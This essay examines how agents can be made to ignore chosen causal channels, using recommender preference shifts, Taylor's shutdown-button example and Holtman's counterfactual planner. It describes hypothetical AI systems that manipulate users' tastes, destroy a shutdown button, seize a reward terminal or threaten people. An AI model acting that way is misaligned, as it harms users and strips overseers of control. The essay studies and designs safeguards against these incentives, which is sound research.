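# Whether an agent's choice of which variables to hold fixed can be principled

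## What it means for an agent to hold a variable fixed

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees next. Companies usually train these systems to maximise some measure of engagement, such as clicks. A recommender can get clicks by learning what a user likes, but also by changing what the user likes, since a person with narrower or more extreme tastes may be easier to predict. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that training over long horizons gives a recommender a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Recommenders already have some influence of this kind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) cites earlier findings that changes in recommendation algorithms can affect users' moods, beliefs and preferences.

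A designer who dislikes how a recommender system changes users' tastes could try to reward it for producing good tastes, but then somebody has to specify which tastes are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call that an unenviable task and propose that the system instead rank its recommendations without counting their effects on the user's tastes. The system still affects those tastes, but it is not rewarded for doing so.

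Such a system ranks its actions by how some variables respond to them and leaves out how other variables respond. The line between the two groups is its held-fixed boundary. Designers have considered similar boundaries for an agent's effect on its own reward code and on the people who oversee it. If a recommender should ignore its effect on users' tastes, someone still has to decide whether it should also ignore its effect on their moods, knowledge, and loyalty to the platform. The question is whether anything beyond the designer's preference settles where the boundary goes.

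### Variables, arrows and interventions

In causal modelling, a variable is a feature of a situation that can take different values. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) models a recommender with three variables: the posts it shows (D), the user's opinion after seeing them (O) and the resulting clicks (U). A causal graph draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, in this case from D to O, from D to U and from O to U. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables the model includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes. If the model also included the user's mood, as something that posts affect and that in turn affects opinion, the direct effect of posts on opinion may become an indirect one.

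A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and a noise term representing everything the model omits. To put invented numbers on the example, suppose a user ends up either moderate or polarised. Political posts polarise everyone who sees them. Among users shown apolitical posts, one in ten becomes polarised anyway, through friends or the news, and the noise term covers those cases. A moderate user clicks on 5% of apolitical posts and 3% of political ones. A polarised user clicks on 2% of apolitical posts and 9% of political ones.

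An intervention sets a variable from outside. The intervention do(D = political) replaces the equation for D with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. All users then become polarised, and the recommender gets 9 clicks per hundred posts. Under do(D = apolitical), nine users in ten stay moderate, and the expected number of clicks per hundred posts is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. A recommender that simply maximises clicks therefore shows political posts.

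An intervention can rule out explanations that an observation leaves open. If a platform's logs show that political posts get more clicks, the reason may be that the system had been sending them to people who were already polarised. Assigning posts by coin flip would remove that explanation. The difficulty is worse when the system keeps learning. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) observes that it then becomes hard to know whether the system has learned about its users, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave conveniently.

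A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some variable had taken another value while the noise terms stayed the same. For example, in this model, a user who saw political posts and became polarised would have stayed moderate with probability 0.9 if she had seen apolitical posts instead.

It is also possible to nest one such claim inside another, and holding a variable fixed depends on doing so. How many clicks would political posts get from a user whose opinion was the one she would have had under *apolitical* posts? The answer is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6. For nine users in ten this combination never occurs, because in the model a political post always polarises its reader. The equations give it a value all the same. Here are all four combinations, in expected clicks per hundred posts:

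| Posts shown | Opinion as apolitical posts would leave it | Opinion as political posts would leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 4.7 | 2 |
| Political | 3.6 | 9 |

Only 4.7 and 9 are forecasts of what will happen if the recommender acts. The other two figures exist for the purposes of calculation.

### Keeping constant, ignoring, and treating as independent

People say "hold the user's opinion fixed" and mean at least three different things by it.

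Holding a user's opinion fixed may mean keeping it constant. A recommender agent built to do this is penalized whenever the opinion changes, so it has a reason to control the opinion, even if only to keep it where it is. The agent would avoid political posts, which sounds right. But one user in ten drifts for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as a news story or a friend, and the agent would have a reason to stop that too, by burying the story or drowning out the friend.

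Holding the user's opinion fixed may mean that the agent ignores its own effect on the opinion but still reacts to the opinion itself. Such an agent needs a default action, and it treats the opinion as whatever it would be if the agent took that action. With apolitical posts as the default, it compares the figures in the left-hand column, 4.7 and 3.6, and shows apolitical posts. If it learns that this user has already become polarised through her friends, it compares 2 with 9 instead and switches to political posts. So the agent will make use of a change in opinion that happens anyway, though it does not try to cause one.

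Farquhar and colleagues built a toy world that shows the same pattern. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path a reward of 10, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects the 10, while an agent that evaluates its actions as though the person's position were fixed takes the long path and collects 1. When the researchers made this second agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person in by accident. It then took the short path, and its average reward rose to 1.43. They regard this responsiveness as desirable in many cases. One drawback is that an agent that gives no weight to its effect on the person's position has no more reason to pull him out of the river than to push him in. Ignoring an effect also does not prevent it.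 In their recommender simulation, removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences without stopping it, and even purely random recommendations caused some drift.

Holding the opinion fixed can also mean believing that it is independent of one's choice. A farmer picking a crop is right to believe this about the weather. A recommender that believes it about opinions is wrong, because its model has no arrow from posts to opinion. Let p be the probability it assigns to the user's being polarised. It expects 5 − 3p clicks from apolitical posts and 3 + 6p from political ones, so it prefers political posts once p exceeds 2/9. Whichever kind it has been showing, its data lead it to continue, since it estimates p at 0.1 after showing apolitical posts and at 1 after showing political ones. The agent that knowingly ignores its effect avoids this problem because the default action determines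 which opinion it assumes, although it would still show political posts if its designer had made them the default.

Whether a variable is independent of one's choice also depends on what counts as one's choice. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider two robots that run the same code and have had the same experiences. They ask whether one robot should reason as though its decision controls both, and answer that it depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". The other robot's action is part of the choice if the boundary includes both robots, and independent of it otherwise.

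### Cutting arrows into an action and out of it

It can look as though ignoring an effect is just another intervention, since both remove arrows from a graph. They remove different arrows.

Suppose the graph also contains the user's browsing history, with one arrow to the posts, because the system normally uses the history to choose them, and another to the opinion. The intervention do(D = political) cuts the arrow from history to posts because it overrides the system's usual way of choosing them. The arrows from posts to opinion and from posts to clicks stay in place, so the posts still affect both. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, marks the removal of arrows into a variable with a bar over its name, and the removal of arrows out of it with a bar underneath. His *do-calculus*, a set of rules for turning claims about interventions into claims about observed data, uses the removal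 of outgoing arrows as a test. If posts and clicks are still associated after every arrow out of posts is removed, something other than the posts' effects must connect them, and an analyst cannot estimate the effect directly from their association in the logs.

An agent that ignores its effect on opinion makes a narrower cut to the outgoing arrows, deleting the one from posts to opinion and keeping the one from posts to clicks. The deleted arrow represents a real effect that the designer may be well aware of. An ordinary intervention gives the agent a forecast of what its action will do, whereas this cut gives it a deliberately false model, used only for ranking.

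*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) defines this operation precisely. An *edge intervention* lets a variable take different values along different outgoing arrows. Setting D to "political" along the arrow to clicks and "apolitical" along the arrow to opinion gives the 3.6 in the table. Switching from apolitical to political posts has a total effect of 9 − 4.7 = 4.3 clicks. The switch loses 1.1 clicks along the direct arrow (3.6 − 4.7) and gains 5.4 through the change of opinion (9 − 3.6). Political posts would therefore get fewer clicks than apolitical posts if users kept the opinions they would have after seeing apolitical posts, and they get more overall only because they change those opinions. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives build this kind of split into what an agent maximises.

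The split may not describe anything that could happen. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen recommend talking of edge interventions only where one can at least conceive of assigning the relevant component of a treatment separately. In their example, if smoking harms the heart only through nicotine, nicotine-free cigarettes would affect the heart as not smoking would, but leave the other effects of smoking in place. A rough counterpart for the recommender is Everitt and colleagues' suggestion to train a model to predict how many clicks each post would get if a user saw it on its own, before earlier posts had influenced her opinion. How close this counterpart is depends on how quickly opinions change.

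A designer might also remove *every* arrow into opinion, not just the one from the agent's action, and set opinion to a constant. Pearl distinguishes the two operations. The *controlled direct effect* sets the intermediate variable to a chosen value, and with opinion set to "moderate", political posts lose by 2 clicks (3 against 5). The *natural direct effect* leaves the intermediate variable at the level it had before the change, and political posts lose by 1.1. The results differ because one user in ten drifts regardless of the agent's influence. An agent that ignores only its own influence still accounts for that user, whom it would overlook if it assumed everyone was moderate.

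### Partial agency

In his September 2019 essay *Partial Agency*, Abram Demski gave a general name to agents that optimise through some channels of influence but not others. The essay starts from three descriptions that he and two other researchers had been using for what looked like the same thing.

*Stop-gradients* is the most mathematical of them. A gradient, in the training of a neural network, is the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters to improve its score, and a stop-gradient is an instruction to leave one route of influence out when working that direction out. Demski's example is the Nash equilibrium of game theory, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Write the payoff as f(x, y), where x is the agent's own strategy acting directly, and y is the same strategy as the other players know it and respond to it. In reality x and y are always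 equal. The equilibrium strategy s nevertheless satisfies

s = the value of x that maximises f(x, s).

The agent optimises the first argument and holds the second fixed, even though its own strategy determines both. The solution must therefore be a fixed point, a strategy that is the best response to itself. When the strategy changes, the payoff changes by the sum of two slopes, one for each argument, but the agent follows only the first. This can leave the agent worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver whose opponent knows and adapts to her strategy would do better to go straight more often than she does in equilibrium.

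The recommender's table is a payoff function of this form. Its first argument is the row (the posts the user sees) and its second is the column (the posts that shaped her opinion). A full agent knows that the row and column change together, so it compares 4.7 with 9, while a partial agent holds the column fixed and compares the entries within it.

*Myopia* describes the same phenomenon in terms of time. Researchers train an agent over many rounds of a game but credit each action only with the reward from its own round, so the agent learns to play each round as if it were the only one. It does not accept a small loss now in exchange for a large gain later.

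Demski uses the word *directionality* for the question of which of two things should change when they don't match. When beliefs and reality disagree, a sensible agent changes its beliefs, but a measure of accuracy improves just as much if reality changes to fit the beliefs. Demski argues that ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict given answers to given questions, mostly gets the direction right without anyone arranging it. Suppose the network could give up some accuracy on one question to make a later question easier. The loss on the earlier question counts against the parts of the network that caused it, while the gain on the later question is credited to whichever parts answered it well, which may be different parts. The manipulative behavior therefore tends to disappear.

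These descriptions are not equivalent. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the same forum, objected that a network might learn to care about the number stored in memory as its error, and might then tamper with that number within a single question. The network would be perfectly myopic but would still be changing the world to meet its objective. Demski agreed that the notions were not equivalent and that myopia might be the weaker condition. The recommender is a simpler example. If users' opinions shift before the system counts the clicks, a recommender that cares only about the present round still does best by polarising them. Cutting that particular channel of influence would hold their opinions fixed, but shortening the system's horizon would not.

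Demski also counts respecting an off button and not manipulating humans as partial agency, though he warns that the concept is "probably confused". He had long assumed that pressure towards full agency would defeat attempts to engineer partial agency. But the case of belief impressed him because the one-way restriction there seems to be exactly what anyone would want, rather than a crude limit imposed from outside. He hoped for a version of corrigibility (an agent's willingness to let people correct it) whose restrictions would be just as fitting.

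### What "principled" could mean

Demski hopes for a boundary that is more than a designer's arbitrary choice, and a boundary can meet that standard in more than one way.

The most demanding standard is that facts about the world determine which effects an agent should leave out. Two designers who agreed about every cause and effect would then have to agree about what to leave out, whatever they wanted their agents for. The recommender seems unlikely to meet this standard, because nothing in its equations marks the arrow from posts to opinion as the one to ignore. In the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, recommendations altered both users' preferences and their loyalty to the platform. They left out the effect on preferences but counted the effect on loyalty, on the ground that it is untoward to influence preferences but fine to earn loyalty through good service. This is a sensible judgement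 about what is fair to users. To meet the demanding standard, however, one would need to find a causal difference between the two effects that justifies treating them differently.

A more modest standard is that once someone has chosen a purpose, the facts determine which variables to hold fixed. For example, if the purpose of beliefs is to describe the world accurately, they should change to fit the world, not the reverse. Several of the reasons that Farquhar and colleagues give for leaving a variable out meet this standard. The law may forbid a trading system to move a market price deliberately. A performance measure that a second system relies on stops being useful if the first system games it. Given the purpose of obeying the law or keeping the measure informative, it is largely a factual matter which variable needs protecting.

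User preferences are harder, because "serve the user" could mean the user as they were before the recommendations or as they are after them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues that designers need to know people's preferences about their own preferences. Someone may want to develop a taste for opera but not for outrage. On that view, the designer states the purpose and the users' own wishes settle which preferences the system may change. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* grants that asking users is promising but denies that it eliminates value judgements, because some of these wishes conflict with platforms' interests and respecting others may be ethically unacceptable. The objection seems right, and it shows that the designer may have to build a lot into the stated purpose before facts about users can settle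 the rest.

Under the weakest standard, the boundary need only be consistent and stable, meaning that it does not lead the agent to contradict itself and that it survives as the agent learns more. Any agent needs at least this, since a boundary that moves with every update protects nothing. But a stable boundary can still be one that nobody would defend. The recommender that treated opinions as independent of its choices had two stable habits: showing apolitical posts to mostly moderate users, and showing political posts to users whom those posts had polarised. Each was the best response to the opinions it produced, so a designer who required only stability would have no grounds for preferring either.

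## How an objective can leave out effects that pass through a chosen variable

A designer who wants a system to ignore one of its own effects has to express this as a quantity the system can maximise. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, made an early attempt, based on an idea of Chris Olah's. Let A be the agent's action, C the outcome its objective depends on, and B the variable whose response to A it should ignore. In Taylor's example, C is the amount of reward the agent receives and B is the source code of the program that computes the reward. An agent that maximised reward while ignoring its effect through B would have no reason to rewrite the code.

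Taylor's rule uses the action twice. The agent acts according to a probability distribution d over actions, and a draw from d determines B. A separate draw, from some candidate distribution d′, then determines C together with that B. The candidate's score is

v(d′, given d) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The distribution d counts as optimal if no candidate scores better against d than d itself does. This makes d a best response to itself, like a strategy in a Nash equilibrium. The agent's policy determines B, but the agent optimises as though something else determined it.

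Taylor tries the rule on an agent with a shutdown button and four possible actions. If nobody presses the button, utility is the number of paperclips the agent makes. If somebody presses it, the agent gets utility only for shutting down.

| Action | Does the button get pressed? | Utility given a pressed button | Utility given an unpressed button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 10 | 0 |
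| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes, by people | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary maximiser would get 0, 5, 0 and 9 from these actions, so it destroys the button. Under Taylor's rule no single action is optimal. If the agent is certain to shut down, people leave the button unpressed, and with the button unpressed it should have made paperclips. If it is certain to make 10 paperclips, people press the button, and with the button pressed it should have shut down. The only solution is to toss a fair coin between those two actions. People then press the button half the time, and the agent values each of the two actions at 5, pressing the button itself at 2.5 and destroying the button at 4.5.

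The agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but does badly by its own utility function. When the coin flip selects shutting down, nobody has pressed the button and the agent has made no paperclips, so the outcome is worth 0. When the flip selects making paperclips, people press the button, and the paperclips are worth 0 too. The figure of 5 comes from combinations of action and button that never occur.

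The recommender raises a different problem, because Taylor's rule permits both of its policies, showing apolitical posts and showing political ones. Each is the best response to the opinions it produces. The rule doesn't reward the system for polarising its users, but it also gives a system that already polarises them no incentive to stop. To rule out the polarising policy, the calculation has to assume opinions that are determined by something other than the agent's own policy.

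### The path-specific objective

In Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective, the designer chooses a default action, which determines the assumed opinion. The calculation has four steps.

First, the designer splits the state of the world into a delicate part Z and a robust part S. A variable is *delicate* if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A user's political beliefs are a likely example. Everything else goes into S.

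Second, the designer picks a default action ā and a policy for the agent's later decisions, since those decisions also affect what happens to Z after today. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy that the agent currently expects its future self to follow.

Third, the agent works out the values that Z would take, now and later, if it took the default action. We write these as Z(ā, ε), where ε stands for all the noise terms.

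Fourth, it scores each candidate action a by the utility that would result if a had its usual effects on everything except Z, and Z took its default values:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā, ε), ε)].

For the recommender, with apolitical posts as the default, these scores are the same 4.7 and 3.6 as before. Subtracting the default action's utility from each score gives the path-specific effect. The ranking doesn't change, because the same amount is subtracted from every score.

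Over several time steps, an agent could still steer Z indirectly even if the objective cuts the arrows from actions to Z. For example, a good recommendation makes a user more loyal, a loyal user sees more posts, and those posts shape her tastes (Z). The objective therefore also has to cut the arrows to later values of Z from the robust state, which includes her loyalty. It keeps the arrows from Z to other variables, because the agent is supposed to take the user's tastes into account.

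The formula uses the same noise terms in both places, which matters when the agent can observe something about Z. Suppose one user in ten has become polarised through friends or the news, and browsing histories reveal which users these are. A path-specific agent shows political posts to them and apolitical posts to everyone else, and it expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4 clicks per hundred posts. Taylor's rule draws the opinion separately from the history, so an agent following it can't use the history to predict the opinion. Even with the better of its two habits, it shows apolitical posts to everybody and gets 4.7.

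Researchers outside AI safety use the one-step version of this calculation. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) gives a rule of the same form for choosing medical treatments. It cites earlier HIV work that aimed to pick the antiretroviral therapy with the best effect on a patient's CD4 immune cell count, with the patient's adherence set to what it would have been under a reference treatment. Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, apply the calculation to choosing among advertisements when an analyst wants to exclude one route to a click, such as the advertisement's position. They assume that somebody has already chosen the reference option from domain knowledge.

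### Testing for an incentive

To check that the cut has done its job, one needs a definition of the incentive it is meant to remove. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if the following holds for every optimal policy. Keep the policy's action as it is, but give X the value that some other action d would have given it. If expected utility changes, the agent's influence on X was doing some work:

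E[U with X as d would leave it] ≠ E[U].

The plain click-maximiser shows political posts and gets 9 clicks. If its users instead had the opinions that apolitical posts would have left them with, it would get 3.6. It therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

The graph alone is also enough to test whether an instrumental control incentive on X is possible, meaning that at least one set of equations that fits the graph would produce it. With a single decision, the incentive is possible exactly when the graph contains a directed path from the decision, through X, to utility. In the original recommender, the path D → O → U runs through opinion, and the path-specific objective removes its first arrow.

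The definition is narrower than it may look. The agent might gain a great deal from setting a user's original opinion, the one she had before it showed her anything, but it has no instrumental control incentive on that opinion because no arrow leads there from its decision. An agent also has no such incentive on a variable that it changes every time it acts, if the change is a by-product that earns it nothing. The test cannot compare the strength of two incentives, or help a designer who has the graph wrong.

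*MONA* (2025) applies the same test to a training method in which the agent optimises only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. In the graph, such an agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not later states, so here the training method sets the boundary. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this incentive from intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy, but shows that the two share graphical criteria. This gives some support to Farquhar and colleagues' description of their agent as not intending to affect the delicate state.

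### The ice cream and the simulated recommender

In the ice-cream world, the agent gets a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short path. The person blocks the short path until he is in the river, and pushing him in earns no reward by itself. The path-specific agent calculates its score with the person's position fixed at "on the path". In that calculation, the short path stays blocked even after a push, so the best available score is 1, from taking the long path.

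Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents on what a designer would really want, deducting 11 points for a push. The agents never saw this second score.

| Agent | Average reward | Average after the penalty for pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, acting at random a tenth of the time | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last row shows the agent that sometimes knocks the person in by accident and then takes the short path. These accidents lower its second score, but it recovers most of the loss by reacting to them. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write a penalty, unlike this simple world, where the designer could have just told the agent about it.

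User preferences are such a case, and Farquhar and colleagues studied them with a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws some users, with loyal types more likely to be drawn, and the recommender picks an article for each. The probability that a user clicks depends on her type's interest in that type of article. A click makes her type more loyal. The simulation also assumes that users become slightly more interested in whatever they are shown.

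The recommenders are small neural networks that learn to predict what users want. Every ten steps, a procedure called *population-based training* copies the best performers over the worst. This selection can favour a network for having made its users more predictable, even if the network's own learning rule doesn't encourage that. Farquhar and colleagues therefore chose which networks to copy by computing how well each would have done if its users' preferences had taken some default value. They didn't apply this change to loyalty.

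Each version ran for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. Preferences ended up closer to their starting point than under ordinary training, while prediction accuracy and the rate at which loyalty changed were about the same. The extra computation added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted somewhat, as they did even under random recommendations. An accurate recommender often shows people the same topic, and in this simulation that alone strengthens their taste for it.

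The experiment is good evidence that the method weakens one source of drift, but it cannot show that users were better off. The researchers say they had no score for desirable preferences to compare against, and they would not have needed the method if they had one.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which keeps moving the networks between groups of users so that no network benefits for long from the changes it causes. It worked in their simplest tests but not in content recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues found the same. Swapping slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning, but later increased the drift because the networks became more accurate.

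### What the designer has to supply

Before an agent can use a path-specific objective, someone has to name the delicate variables, draw the graph that contains them, choose a default action and a policy for later steps, and find a way to estimate what Z would have been. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide reality into variables in real settings, that beliefs are hard to observe, and that deciding what is delicate is ethically complicated.

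For the estimate of Z they offer three baselines.

| Baseline | Value given to Z | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What Z would become if the agent followed some trusted policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State | What a rule for Z's usual development predicts from its present value | The designer knows how Z tends to change |
| Fixed state | Z's present value | The designer can record Z and expects it to change little |

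In the recommender simulation, the policy baseline recommended articles at random. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the fixed-state baseline used users' initial preferences. All three reduced the drift by similar amounts, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more.

Farquhar and colleagues call the policy baseline the most principled of the three and describe the other two as heuristics. It is the most principled in that it follows the definition of a path-specific effect most closely. The designer still has to decide which policy to trust, which the definition does not specify.

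Several earlier proposals are particular choices of delicate variable and baseline. Everitt and colleagues' separately trained model of clicks is a fixed-state baseline with the user's preferences as Z. *Decoupled approval*, a method against reward tampering, gives the agent feedback on a different action from the one it took. Farquhar and colleagues read it as a policy baseline in which the trusted policy is the agent's own, which makes it similar to Taylor's rule. Their own method requires a default that does not depend on the current policy, so that ordinary training algorithms will converge, whereas Taylor's rule needs a method for finding equilibria.

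The fixed-state baseline can perpetuate the preferences a person starts with, though it looks like the most neutral choice because it takes people as they are. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob values each exposure at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he values it at 100. If the exposure stops, he returns to his natural state. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later gains outweigh the first loss. A system that scores every step by his initial preferences won't expose him if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep exposing him indefinitely, which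 Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in.

They also point out that the same numbers can fit a different story, in which the AI system's influence seems desirable. Suppose the numbers described a man who hates exercise until he has been doing it for a while. The mathematics would be identical, but many people would want the system to push him to exercise. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right standard may sometimes be impossible to determine from the formal structure alone. This seems to me a serious problem for anyone who hopes that the causal facts in such a model will determine the default.

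The baseline also needs a starting point, and Farquhar and colleagues' agent resets it to the current state of the world at each decision. This lets the agent in the ice-cream world respond once the person is in the river. But anything the agent has already done to Z, by accident or as a side effect, becomes part of the new starting point. A baseline that continued from the first day would track what the user's tastes would have been without the agent, but it would become less and less relevant to the actual user.

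### Why experiments cannot supply the score

A designer might hope to skip the modelling and measure the scores directly. In the one-step case this is sometimes possible. With Y for the outcome, Shrivastava and colleagues show that

score(a) = Σ over z of E[Y | Z = z, do(a)] × P(Z = z | do(ā)).

Researchers can measure both parts with ordinary experiments. They show the default posts to some users and count how many end up with each opinion, then show the candidate posts to other users and record how often people with each opinion click.

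The formula assumes, roughly, that nothing unmeasured influences both Z and the outcome. Data alone cannot confirm this, and the data needed to apply the formula may not exist. In the invented recommender, political posts polarise everyone who reads them, so there are no moderate users who have just read one, and nobody can measure how often such users would click. If one reader in a hundred stayed moderate, a platform would have to show political posts to about a hundred people to observe one. Shrivastava and colleagues find that rare values of Z slow down their method for this reason. The rare reader who stays moderate may also be unusual in other ways. If she hardly reads the posts, for example, her clicks reveal little about anyone else's, and the assumption fails.

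The situation is worse with more than one time step, because experiments generally cannot identify the effect at all, however much data they produce. Farquhar and colleagues show this using an earlier theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. In the recommender, the obstacle is the user's loyalty, which affects both her clicks and her later preferences. The objective counts the direct effect on clicks but leaves out the effect on preferences. Computing the score therefore requires a user who, when she decides whether to click, is as loyal as the candidate posts would make her and, when her preferences form, is as loyal as the default posts would have made her, but an experiment can put her through only one of these histories.

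A simulator can do better because it can run the same user twice with the same noise terms and combine the results, but the score is then only as accurate as the simulator. Farquhar and colleagues note that even an inaccurate estimate of Z removes the instrumental control incentive, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. This is useful, but it means the absence of an incentive is no evidence that the designer got the counterfactual right. An agent that assumed all its users were already polarised would have no incentive to polarise them but would still show them political posts.

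### Side effects and stand-ins

Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate variable is *stable*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as being unlikely to be harmed by actions that are not aimed at it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even being used as a mallet. They expect stability in parts of a system that can be isolated, such as the code that implements a reward function, and perhaps in political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many directions. One bad outcome is enough to prove that a variable is unstable, but proving stability is much harder, and they leave it as an open problem.

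A small change would make the recommender's users unstable. Suppose moderate users clicked on 6% of political posts instead of 3%. With opinion held at its apolitical default, political posts would score 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 9 = 6.3, against 4.7 for apolitical ones. The path-specific agent would show political posts because users already prefer them, and everyone would become polarised.

In 2021, Armstrong and Gorman raised a related objection about cases where the delicate variable shares information with other variables that the agent is free to influence. Suppose that political posts polarise people and also teach them the names of politicians. Everyone who has read the posts is then both polarised and well informed, and clicks on 9% of them. A system that learns from these data could attribute the high click rate to polarisation or to knowledge, since both explanations fit equally well. If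 it attributes the rate to knowledge, setting opinion back to "moderate" does not change the prediction. Political posts still score 9, and the system behaves as it would have without the path-specific objective.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained their way may still affect Z systematically as a side effect. They treat the shared information as one way a variable can fail to be stable, and they leave incentivised side effects to future work. The word "instrumental" in "instrumental control incentive" likewise restricts the concept to influence that the agent uses as a means. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, has since added a separate concept, the *impact incentive*, which covers both influence used as a means and side effects.

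This reply deals with the recommender that radicalises people because they already like radical posts, but I don't think it fully answers Armstrong and Gorman. In their case the designer has cut the correct arrow in the correct graph, and the learned equations undo the cut by letting one variable stand in for another. The agent then chooses the same posts it would have chosen if it were trying to polarise people. A designer could respond by holding knowledge fixed too, but then the recommender would get no credit for informing anyone. So which variables need to be held fixed depends on what else in the agent's data carries information about the variable the designer cares about. That is at least a factual question, though the answer may require the designer to leave out effects that nobody objects to.

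### Planning in a model that is wrong on purpose

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, makes the cut easier to see by building it into the agent's design. Holtman draws two diagrams for each agent. The *learning world* shows the agent in its actual environment, collecting observations to learn how that environment behaves. The *planning world* is the model in which the agent looks for the best action. An ordinary agent's planning world is the most accurate projection it can make. A counterfactual planner alters the learned model in ways its designer has specified, finds the best action in the altered model, and performs that action in the real world.

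Holtman's main example is an agent that makes paperclips and has an input terminal through which people can correct its reward function. On each step, the agent can either make 10 paperclips or use its actuators to type in a new reward function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. If its planning world is accurate, typing in the new function yields far more reward. The difference is so large that even a 1% chance of winning a fight over the terminal would be enough reason for the agent to start one.

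In the counterfactual version, the designer reroutes the arrows in the planning world so that the reward function now on the terminal determines all future rewards. In that world, typing in a different function gains the agent no extra reward now or later, so it makes paperclips. People can still correct the agent by changing the function on the terminal, because it reads the terminal again on the next step and plans with whatever function it finds there. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this is a fixed-state baseline, with the signal from the terminal as the delicate variable.

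Holtman's general recipe is to find every path in the planning world that runs from a decision through the chosen variable to utility, and to delete or reroute it. Some edit always removes these paths, since one could delete utility altogether, but the difficulty is making one that leaves the agent useful.

Even a successful edit covers only the variable it names. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it could still make paperclips from the terminal's metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a nearer supply of scrap. A similar problem affects an agent whose planning world has no working stop button. Although it has no direct reason to protect itself from the button, it might plan to threaten people into making paperclips. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that threats work better once people cannot reach the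 button. Holtman calls this an indirect incentive and expects designers to need several safety mechanisms at once.

Holtman argues that people who expect a clever enough agent to notice that the button could keep it from its goal, and so remove the button, are confusing two agents. The agent with the goal of making paperclips exists only in the planning world, where the button does nothing. The real agent carries out the actions that the planning procedure selects. One can invent a reward function that makes this behaviour rational, but one can do the same for any behaviour.

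This reply relies on a distinction between using a causal model as a theory and using it as a specification. Holtman illustrates it with a game in which a player throws two dice and adds up the numbers. Suppose both dice show 1 and the player writes down 12. This refutes the model of the game if the model is a theory, but if it is a specification, the player has made a mistake. Holtman uses causal models as specifications for agents and leaves aside the philosophical debate over their use as theories. On that approach, whether or not we say the agent has a false belief, evidence can correct the model it learns, but no observation can show that the designer altered the wrong arrow.

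## The case that counterfactuals belong to the agent's model

Holtman's designer knowingly gives a planner a false causal model. Some philosophers would say that such a model can get fewer facts wrong than one might think. If physics contains no causes, the claim that political posts polarise users depends partly on the standpoint of someone deciding what to do. This can seem to make the choice of what to hold fixed easier to defend, because a designer who deletes an arrow would be removing something that existed only in a model.

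### Russell's argument

The classic attack on causes is Bertrand Russell's 1912 lecture *On the Notion of Cause, with Applications to the Free-Will Problem*. Russell attacked the "law of causality", which philosophers took to be a foundation of science. Stated precisely, the law is that for any event there is a second event and an interval of time such that, whenever the first occurs, the second follows after that interval.

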